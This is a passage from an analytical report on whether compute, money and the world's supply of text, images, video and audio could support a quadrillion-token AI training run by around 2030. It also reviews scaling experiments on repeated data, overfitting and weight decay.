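According to the 2024 estimate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about that many worldwide by the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again in both 2026 and 2027, 20 million would be about 11 percent of the stock at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip supply therefore looks like less of an obstacle to a run of that size than it did in 2024.

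Developers need chips both to train models and to serve customers. Demand for tokens from AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a longer training run competes with paying customers for chips. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that this is unlikely to hold training back. A better-trained model needs less compute in use to reach a given quality, so it makes sense to spend similar amounts on training and serving. A single frontier run also used only about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity while it lasted, which left plenty of room to grow.

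### Latency

A model trains on text in batches, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each one. The batches have to run one after another, and each takes a minimum time because the calculation passes through the layers in sequence and the chips have to exchange results. Developers can put more tokens into each batch, but above the critical batch size, larger batches barely speed up learning.

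Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the speculated batch size for OpenAI's GPT-4, so a quadrillion tokens would make about 17 million batches. As a pessimistic case, it considered data centers scattered across the United States on an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. The speed of light in glass would then delay each update by 110 milliseconds, which adds up to about three weeks over 17 million updates. Such a network could process around 10 quadrillion tokens in 300 days. The links between sites would also need enough bandwidth to carry updates for trillions of parameters, but Epoch AI considered this a modest expense compared with the chips.

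Latency is therefore the weakest physical limit on a quadrillion-token run. It would matter for runs much larger than power and chips allow.

### The length of a run

A developer short of chips could train for longer, but only up to a point. Anyone who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for a long time, or wait and use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3 times a year and the performance of hardware per dollar 1.35 times, or about 4 times a year combined. A run that starts T years before the deadline gets compute in proportion to T but misses T years of progress, so its value is proportional to:

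T / 4.05^T

The best length for a training run is 1/ln(4.05) years, or 0.71 years (about eight and a half months). A longer run would produce a worse model than a shorter run that started later. The estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

From 2020, the training time of frontier models grew about 1.4 times a year, a rate at which it would have reached the limit around May 2027. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, and the matching growth in data would fall from 2.2 times a year to 1.9 times.

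Reports of two-month runs suggest that developers stopped well short of the limit. A company that wanted one exceptionally large run could extend it from two months to eight and a half on the same chips, which would provide about four times the compute and, at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, twice as many tokens. It would also occupy the chips for most of a year while competitors released several models.

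### Money

Nesov argues that limits on spending will slow the growth of compute before physical limits do. He estimates that the speed of the largest training systems grew by a factor of 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026, while compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and higher spending made up the difference. OpenAI's 2026 system in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. On the same trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls "still borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks is unlikely unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

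Compute would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Once spending levels off, compute can grow only as fast as it gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. If the ratio of training tokens to model parameters stayed constant, data would then grow by a factor of less than 1.2 a year.

Slower growth in computing power after 2028 would mainly affect projections for the years after 2030. Growth of 1.4 times a year from Nesov's 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 gives about 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the same as Epoch AI's 2025 forecast. At 20 tokens per parameter, developers would first have enough compute to train on a quadrillion tokens in about 2033.

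Readers of the post disputed how sharp the slowdown would be. One suggested that developers could get more for their money if Nvidia's large profit margins disappeared. Nesov replied that margins were at most about 60 percent of the cost of a system, and that removing them would be a one-time saving of less than three years out of 22. Another reader estimated growth from the supply side by multiplying improvements in chips by growth in chip production and in the share of chips that go into a single run. This gave about 3.4 times a year for the near future, in line with Nesov's figure. For later decades it gave about 1.56 times a year, since production and efficiency would still improve after the share had stopped rising. Nesov largely accepted this, allowed for slow growth in spending, and moved his date from 2050 to 2045.

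Other replies gave reasons for a worse outlook. Chip factories could reach their capacity around 2028 even if investors kept paying. If spending on chips stopped growing, budgets for research into better chips would stop growing too, which could push growth below 1.4 times a year. Nesov did not expect the whole scenario to come true, but he couldn't rule it out.

Evidence from 2026 goes against a funding limit in the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which announced the program when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75. The lenders and Broadcom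 describe the chip financing as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. That is four times the 5-gigawatt system that Nesov's trend implied for that year, though several developers would share the platform.

Nesov's argument still has force for later years. The five largest cloud companies were on track to spend more on capital projects than they earned from operations by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so further growth depends increasingly on outside money. Leading developers have also been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, which can't go on for long. If the top two held 20 percent of the world's compute and grew theirs a third faster than the world total, they would hold about 80 percent within five years, Epoch AI calculates. After that, fourfold annual growth would require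 the whole industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

The cost, too, depends on the model's design. The Information, which describes capital as the main bottleneck in building AI infrastructure, cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the infrastructure for a two-month run on a quadrillion tokens would cost about $1.25 trillion for a dense model trained at 20 tokens per parameter and about $100 billion for a sparse model trained at 240. The lower figure is less than Nesov's for a single system in 2028.

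These limits allow a quadrillion-token run in 2030, at least for a sparse or heavily overtrained model. With 10^29 FLOP, a developer would want about 580 trillion tokens at the classic ratio, 1.3 quadrillion when overtraining by a factor of 5, and 2 quadrillion at Nesov's ratio. All three figures describe how much text a developer could process and would want, and the formula behind them doesn't account for how much text exists. A developer who ran short could repeat the data, build a larger model than the formula gives, or spend the compute on something else.

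## Counts of the text, images and video that exist

Researchers estimate the world's supply of text from samples. Their central estimates range from 130 trillion to 3,100 trillion tokens, largely because they count different things. The lowest covers a single public archive of web pages, and the highest covers all the text people have put online, including text behind logins.

### The indexed web

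The indexed web consists of the pages that search engines have recorded and can return as results. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for it and estimated the size of that index from the number of results Google reports for ordinary words.

If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, Google's index should contain about 250 billion pages. The researchers measured word frequencies in RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, and looked up 100 words, ranging from very common to rare, through Google's search interface for programmers. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

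The reported result counts are rough. Google's ordinary search page gives about half as many results for the same words, so using that page instead could halve the estimate. Changes in vocabulary matter much less, since using word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 changed the estimate by under 10 percent.

In the US government's antitrust case against Google, a government lawyer asked Pandurang Nayak, a Google vice president who works on search, whether the company's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Nayak replied that he didn't know the specific number, "but maybe". The figure is well inside the interval, but this is weak confirmation because it came from the lawyer.

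Turning pages into tokens takes two more numbers. The first is the amount of text on a page, which the researchers took from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2008. The average page in its archive had 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021 (a byte is about one character of English), and they settled on 7,000. The second is the length of a token, about 4 bytes. The central values give:

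250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher because Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range of values, and the range for the page count extends much further above 250 billion than below. The page count is also the main source of uncertainty, since its interval spans a factor of 12, compared with 2.5 for bytes per token and 1.3 for text per page.

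### Common Crawl and the whole web

Common Crawl's archive had more than 250 billion pages by 2024, but these covered only 75 billion distinct addresses because its crawler visits many addresses repeatedly. At 7,000 bytes a page, one copy of each comes to about 130 trillion tokens, which matches the published estimate. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive had passed 300 billion pages by early 2026 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. If the earlier ratio still holds, about 30 percent of those additions are new addresses.

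Many archived pages also contain very little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined the 195 billion page captures that Common Crawl made between January 2019 and August 2026. Only 58 percent had at least 500 characters of main text after software removed menus and other clutter.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on the whole web from the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. They estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and scaled that down for each earlier year in proportion to the number of users. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, or roughly ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate. The method assumes that the average user has always uploaded the same amount of text, and it doesn't subtract text that people later deleted.

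| What the estimate covers | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including text behind logins | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

A quadrillion tokens is about twice the text on the indexed web and a third of the text on the whole web, including spam.

### From raw text to the effective stock

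Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock by first adjusting the raw 510 trillion tokens for quality. The field has no agreed measure of quality, so they called one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. Their main evidence was an experiment by Marion and colleagues, who filtered Common Crawl text down to 20 percent of its original size and then got the best results by discarding half of what remained. Adding the discarded text back worked no better than repeating the best tenth. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from this and the filtering of RefinedWeb that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss. FineWeb, the public collection of English web text, falls within this range, since its makers kept about 15 percent of their tokens.

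They then increased the total for repetition. Training experiments suggested that several passes over a dataset could be worth as much as a dataset 3 to 15 times as large. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of this range to 5, because a gain of 15 would take an impractical number of passes. The two adjustments largely cancel each other out:

| | Share of text kept | Distinct usable tokens (trillion) | Gain from repetition | Effective stock (trillion) |
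|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 percent | 51 | 3 times | 150 |
| Middle | 20 percent | 102 | 4 times | 410 |
| High | 40 percent | 204 | 5 times | 1,020 |

Villalobos and colleagues published a central estimate of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In a separate 2024 study, Epoch AI divided the raw stock by five for quality and multiplied it by five for repetition, which left it at 500 trillion. The difference between 300 and 500 trillion is minor given the uncertainty about the page count.

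The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repeating data, and corresponds to only 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens. Multiplying it by four to account for four epochs of training would count repetition twice and wrongly suggest 1.2 quadrillion tokens of useful training data.

The gap between the trend line and the supply is wider than it first appears, because the trend line projects distinct tokens. A quadrillion distinct tokens is at least ten times the distinct usable text on the indexed web. A developer could still process a quadrillion tokens by repeating all of that text at least ten times, but the last passes would add little.

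### Why the stock grows slowly

The estimate that the stock grows by 0 to 10 percent a year rests partly on broken links and the slow rise in internet users. As further evidence, earlier researchers who used the word-count method found that the size of Google's index fluctuated around a stable average for about a decade. Villalobos and colleagues found this surprising, since the number of Wikipedia pages was growing by 2.6 percent a year and the average web page was getting 2 to 4 percent longer. Internet traffic grew by 24 percent in 2016, but this doesn't show that the stock grew as fast, because most traffic comes from people reading and watching existing content.

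They suggest several explanations. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear. The methods may miss growth outside Western countries, where most new users live. Or Google may limit the size of its index to save money, dropping the least useful pages as better ones arrive. Nayak's testimony fits the last explanation. He agreed that the index had shrunk at one point, and said that a bigger index isn't necessarily better "because you might fill it with junk". If Google does limit its index, a flat index is poor evidence that the web has stopped growing.

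Even a large error in the stock's growth rate would make little difference. After a decade of growing 20 percent a year, the stock would be 2.4 times as large as if it had grown 10 percent a year, and datasets on the trend line grow by that factor in a single year. Epoch AI uses a central rate of about 7 percent, which would increase the stock by half between 2024 and 2030.

### Private messages and closed platforms

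Much of the text that people write is on platforms that require a login. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much by extrapolating from single platforms. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who each write on average one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month. This comes to 7 trillion tokens a year, which the researchers round up to 10 trillion, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook receives 3.6 percent of web traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, all platforms would hold about 3,000 trillion tokens.

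The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit. The researchers used the geometric mean, 760 trillion, and expected it to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Messaging apps may hold even more. In 2020, Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day. At 4.5 tokens per message, that is 165 trillion tokens a year and more than a quadrillion in total. The true figure may be higher, because the average message in the sample had 5.66 words, or about 7 tokens at 0.8 words per token. People also receive over 300 billion emails a day. If a tenth of them are unique and 50 words long, a year of email contains 625 trillion tokens.

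Private text could therefore supply a quadrillion raw tokens by itself. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use it on that scale, because doing so would gravely violate privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text also belongs to competing companies, so no single developer could easily collect it all. If developers kept 20 percent after filtering, as in the middle case for web pages, a quadrillion tokens of messages would become 200 trillion. The share kept might well be lower, since many messages are short and casual.

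### Images, video and audio

The internet holds about 10 trillion images, according to Epoch AI, and people take roughly another trillion photos each year. YouTube has about 14 billion videos averaging ten minutes each, or close to 9 trillion seconds in total. Counting each second of video as one image and rounding up gives a combined total of 20 trillion images.

The number of tokens in an image depends on the tokenizer, which compresses the image into a list of codes that a model can process in the same way as words. Chameleon, a Meta model that works with both text and images, uses 1,024 codes per image, while more efficient methods need as few as 32. Each of those 32 codes carries less information than a text token because it comes from a smaller dictionary, so Epoch AI counts them as 22 text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 30 tokens per image by averaging a theoretical minimum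 of about 3 with the hundreds that image tokenizers often use.

| Tokens per image or second of video | Total for 20 trillion items |
|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 40 trillion |
| 22 (Epoch AI's central value) | 440 trillion |
| 290 (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 5.8 quadrillion |
| 1,024 (Chameleon) | 20 quadrillion |

With Chameleon's tokenizer, the photos that people take in a single year would be enough for a quadrillion-token dataset. At 22 tokens each, all the images and video on the internet would provide less than half a quadrillion tokens. Using more tokens per image doesn't change the image, and most of the extra tokens are probably redundant. A developer could therefore truthfully announce a quadrillion-token dataset made mostly of images, even if it held no more information than a much smaller text dataset.

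The amount of video is also uncertain. YouTube accounts for 7 percent of internet traffic. Villalobos and colleagues assumed it also holds 7 percent of all video, and multiplied YouTube's total by 14 to get 1,350 trillion tokens. Epoch AI later assumed there isn't much more video elsewhere. The earlier estimate may also contain an arithmetic error. A trillion seconds of uploads a year for ten years, at 30 tokens per second, is 300 trillion tokens for YouTube alone, but the paper gives 100 trillion.

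Most of the useful language data in a video may be in the speech. People speak at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second, so transcripts of 10 trillion seconds of video would contain at most 50 trillion tokens. The 143 million podcast episodes in one large index last about 350 billion seconds and would add only roughly a trillion tokens. Developers could also train on the sound itself, and Epoch AI estimates that public audio would provide 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

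Astronomy and genomics have far more data, about 10^18 tokens at face value, or a thousand quadrillion. But at most 0.4 percent of the human genome varies between people, and Epoch AI expects that removing duplicates would reduce biological sequence data to tens of trillions of tokens. It is still unclear whether training on such data improves a language model at all.

Developers have a stronger reason to train on images, because they want models that can understand and produce them. In the few multimodal models with known or rumored figures, images made up 15 to 37 percent of the training data. Non-text data would have to far outweigh text to expand the total supply substantially, and there is little research on whether a model trained that way gets better at language.

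### Epoch AI's path to 20 quadrillion

Epoch AI combined its ranges for all these types of data and estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens in 2030, as an 80 percent interval. (Another passage of the same study gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion.) To show how the top of the range could come about, it worked through an example:

| Step | Running total (quadrillion tokens) |
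|---|---|
| High estimate of text on the indexed web | 2 |
| Add 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each | 6 |
| Assume the stock doubles by 2030 | 12 |
| Remove 80 percent as low quality | 2.4 |
| Train for 10 epochs | 24, or roughly 20 |

Most of these inputs are well above Epoch AI's central values. The example assumes four times as much text, twice as many visual items and more than four times as many tokens per item. It also assumes that the stock doubles instead of growing by half, and it counts ten epochs as ten times the data, although a model learns less from each further pass. Epoch AI presented the example as an illustration and calculated the actual interval with a simulation.

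In the central estimates, text contributes 500 trillion tokens, images and video 440 trillion, and audio about 75 trillion, for a total of about one quadrillion. Growth of 50 percent by 2030 raises the total to 1.5 quadrillion, and the adjustments for quality and repetition cancel out. The result is close to the trend line's 1.9 quadrillion.

Text alone falls well short of the trend line's central figure. The published estimate of the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, which would reach about 400 trillion by 2030 if it grew by 5 percent a year. At the same rate, the top of the estimate's interval, 1 quadrillion, would reach 1.3 quadrillion, enough for a quadrillion-token run but still below the central figure.

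Epoch AI's wider range supports the trend line only weakly. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom, so many different forecasts would fit inside it. The range also counts repeated tokens, which the trend line does not. The 1.5 quadrillion effective tokens correspond to about 300 trillion distinct ones. The high-end example has 2.4 quadrillion distinct tokens before repetition, so a developer trying to match the trend line with distinct data would need almost all of that example's optimistic assumptions to hold.

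### Blocked crawlers and licensed text

Developers cannot collect everything that exists. A website's owner can publish a robots.txt file that lists the crawlers that should stay away from some or all of the site. Compliance is voluntary, but studies cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files.

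Robots.txt restrictions spread quickly after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would respect them. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stricter protocol, cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections. In the year to April 2024, the share of tokens under robots.txt restrictions rose from almost nothing to over 5 percent, and to over 25 percent among the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4, one of the three collections.

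Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, about a tenth of the million most visited websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter blocked OpenAI's. The rate was 4 percent for shopping sites but 55 percent for news outlets rated high for factual reporting.

The blocking sites hold a disproportionate amount of good text. More than 20 percent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, gathered before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl. But newer crawls showed no decline in educational quality. The share of FineWeb that met the educational standard rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterward. Blocking had a clearer effect on news, where the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent between 2020 and 2025. A block applies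 only to new visits, so developers can keep using the copies they already have.

Websites can now enforce a block on crawlers instead of relying on a voluntary file. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for nearly 20 percent of the internet according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, can refuse a crawler's requests. It began blocking training crawlers by default on new domains in 2025, and its *Content Independence Day, one year on* describes a market for paid content that has emerged since. Under Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), new domains from September 15, 2026, block training crawlers by default on pages with ads but admit search crawlers. A block on training also covers crawlers that serve both purposes, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, so a company can't avoid it by using one crawler for both. The defaults apply only to new domains, so their effect on the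 total supply should grow slowly.

Licensing makes the supply different for each developer. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that copyright would affect the quality of the available text more than the amount. Individual bloggers can rarely prove that a developer used their work or afford to sue. Large publishers can do both, but they can also sell a license.

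US courts have so far left developers a legal way to train on books. In June 2025, the federal judge in Bartz v. Anthropic ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Higher courts have yet to settle the question for generative AI. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report on AI companies' bulk purchases of used books, described single orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies.

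Books are valuable for their quality, but there are too few of them to change the total much. A million books of average length contain about 140 billion tokens, or 0.014 percent of a quadrillion. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) cites an estimate of 16 trillion words for all books, or about 20 trillion tokens, close to the 18 trillion that Google's count of books implies.

### Pages written by AI

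The stock estimates cover text written by people, but a growing share of the web contains AI writing. Visokay and colleagues ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They measured how often the software wrongly flagged human writing by using pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed, and how often it missed AI writing by using texts of known origin. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

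| Group of pages | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8 percent |
| No English | 17.0 percent |
| .com sites | 29.5 percent |
| .edu sites | 6.1 percent |
| .gov sites | 5.8 percent |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6 percent |
| Sites least central in that network | 27.5 percent |

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, compared with the other team's 33 percent. The gap shows how much the estimate depends on method. Both teams took pages from Common Crawl and used the same main detector, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the pages it flagged without correcting for its errors.

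The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, although Pew cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite found AI's share of new articles had stayed at around 50 percent since January 2025.

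If the higher estimate is right, the stock of human-written text may have stopped growing. The share of pages with AI text rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, from about 11 to 24 percent. The share without it fell from 89 to 76 percent, a decline of nearly 10 percent a year. Even if total web text grew by 10 percent a year, the highest rate in the estimated range, the amount without AI text would have stayed about the same. This calculation assumes that pages with and without AI text are equally long, and it counts a page as AI text even if a person wrote it and used AI only to edit it.

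Developers still have older archives, which contain almost no AI text, and their filters probably favor the educational and well-connected sites where AI text is rarer. Discarding every affected page would not change the overall picture either. If a developer lost a quarter of the web to AI text and a quarter of the remainder to blocking, 56 percent would be left. That loss is equivalent to about eight months of dataset growth on the trend line. Training experiments are needed to measure how much AI-written text harms a model.

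### Supply across languages

The amount of text on the web varies widely by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the tracking service W3Techs that put English at nearly half of web content, Spanish at 6 percent, Japanese at 5 percent and Chinese at 1.3 percent. If the same share applied to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, about 7 trillion tokens would be Chinese before filtering, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. This estimate is rough because a share of web content is not the same as a share of tokens.

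The share is low partly because much Chinese online activity takes place in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers.

The estimate for the whole indexed web could have similar gaps. About 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but Villalobos and colleagues cite one observatory that puts the English share of web content at 20 percent. If the observatory is right, Common Crawl and Google are missing much of the non-English web, and the total could be up to 2.25 times as large, or about 1,150 trillion tokens.

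Stan reports that China's National Data Administration announced a plan in June 2026 to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, health care and finance. The plan seems aimed more at specialized industrial data than at the trillions of tokens of everyday Chinese writing that remain inside apps.

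## Training experiments with repeated, filtered and machine-made data

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text several times, keep more of what their filters normally discard, have a model write more, or train a larger model on the text they already have. Researchers have tested all four options, but almost always on models and datasets hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those of a frontier run. Their results mostly agree at that scale but differ widely when extrapolated to the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text on the indexed web.

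Most of the experiments measure loss, a model's average error when it predicts text it wasn't trained on. Researchers fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses of many small models and use it to predict the loss of a larger one.

### Repeating the same text

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing text at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on samples of web text for up to 1,500 epochs.

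In the largest comparison, one model with 8.7 billion parameters trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size made four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher. Smaller models also scored about equally well on 19 language tasks whether they trained for one epoch or up to four. Gains continued until about 16 epochs and then almost stopped. Some models trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through.

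The researchers summarized these results in a formula for effective tokens, the amount of new text that would have produced the same loss:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The training runs gave an R* of 15.4. With 100 trillion distinct tokens and four epochs, R is 3:

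100 trillion × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))] = 373 trillion

The model processes 400 trillion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 373 trillion new ones. Further passes add less and less:

| Epochs | Tokens seen (trillion) | Effective tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 197 |
| 4 | 400 | 373 |
| 8 | 800 | 662 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 |

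By this formula, a developer with 100 trillion distinct tokens could get the effect of a quadrillion new ones in 14 or 15 epochs, processing about 1.45 quadrillion tokens in total. No number of epochs would match the trend line's 1.9 quadrillion. If the web holds only 60 trillion usable tokens, repetition alone could give the effect of at most 983 trillion new ones, just short of a quadrillion.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried filling gaps in the data with code. Models trained on half text and half Python did as well on language tasks as models trained on text alone. The researchers concluded that a developer could double a dataset with code, train on it for four epochs, and get nearly the benefit of eight times as much data. But doubling a dataset this way requires as much code as text, and enough code is easier to find for a dataset of 40 billion tokens than for one of 100 trillion.

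### Overfitting and weight decay

In the effective-token formula, repeated text loses value but never makes a model worse. Real models trained on the same text too many times overfit, which means they begin to memorize it and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this and left most of the affected runs out when they fitted the formula. They expected better training settings to prevent it.

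In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model could get from only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, more epochs and more parameters both helped at first and then hurt, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and so makes memorizing harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, larger models always did better.

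The researchers gained more by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match an unlimited number of unlimited-size models trained this way. Fits to datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the advantage would stay roughly constant as datasets grew.

A frontier developer would not have enough compute to achieve most of that gain. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. It used five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, or 35 parameters for every distinct token. At the same ratio, 100 trillion tokens would require 3.5 quadrillion parameters. A single pass over the data would take 2.1 × 10^30 FLOP, ten times the largest run that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030, and the experiments used many passes.

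Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm from repetition directly. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, on between 50 million and 6 billion distinct tokens. They then compared each model's loss with the loss that a standard scaling law predicts if every repeated token counts as new. The simplest version of their law describes the gap with one term:

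overfitting penalty = P × R × (N/U)

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant fitted to the runs. The penalty grows with each pass and with the size of the model relative to the text. With standard weight decay, P was 0.023. Increasing weight decay tenfold lowered P by about 70 percent, to 0.007.

The law agrees well with the 2023 result. It predicts a loss penalty of 0.014 for an 8.7-billion-parameter model given three extra passes over 44 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a difference of about 0.011, or 0.5 percent of a loss a little over 2. Four epochs seemed harmless because the model was small relative to its data.

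The two teams gave opposite advice on how to spend extra compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues favored smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues favored larger models and fewer epochs, and they trained the model that each law gave as the best choice. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the results were:

| Law used to choose the model | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
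|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law, repeated tokens counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is loss converted into the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants the 2023 team had borrowed from another group's experiments. When they refitted those constants to the 2023 team's own runs, the 2023 formula also favored larger models.

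Strong weight decay raises the loss of a model trained for a single epoch, and it helps only when a developer has plenty of compute relative to text. With 250 million distinct tokens, it began to help at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, argued that for any fixed dataset there is a model size beyond which results get worse, even with unlimited compute. Their law adds up the errors from having too few parameters, too little training, and too many parameters for the data. They tested it on four kinds of neural network and on five published sets of language-model runs. It had the lowest prediction error in 16 of 18 tests on runs held back from the fitting.

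This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose models kept improving with size. But Bryant and Liu fitted each version of their law to a single training recipe, while Kim and colleagues increased weight decay as their models grew. The maximum useful size may therefore be set by the training recipe, not the dataset. Nobody has tested this on models much larger than 1 billion parameters.

Researchers are still finding small improvements in how to train on limited data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once with random words hidden. With 200 million to 400 million distinct tokens and strong weight decay already in use, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also tested diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a passage and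 had seemed to learn more from scarce text than ordinary models. At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88 (lower is better). With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor settings for the ordinary model.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that repeating data becomes less useful as models grow. The most direct test, *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026), mixed a small specialized collection with general text and found that the best number of repetitions changed with model size. For a 520-million-parameter model, cutting repetitions of a mathematical collection from 16 to 8 lowered the loss, even though the model trained on fewer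 tokens.

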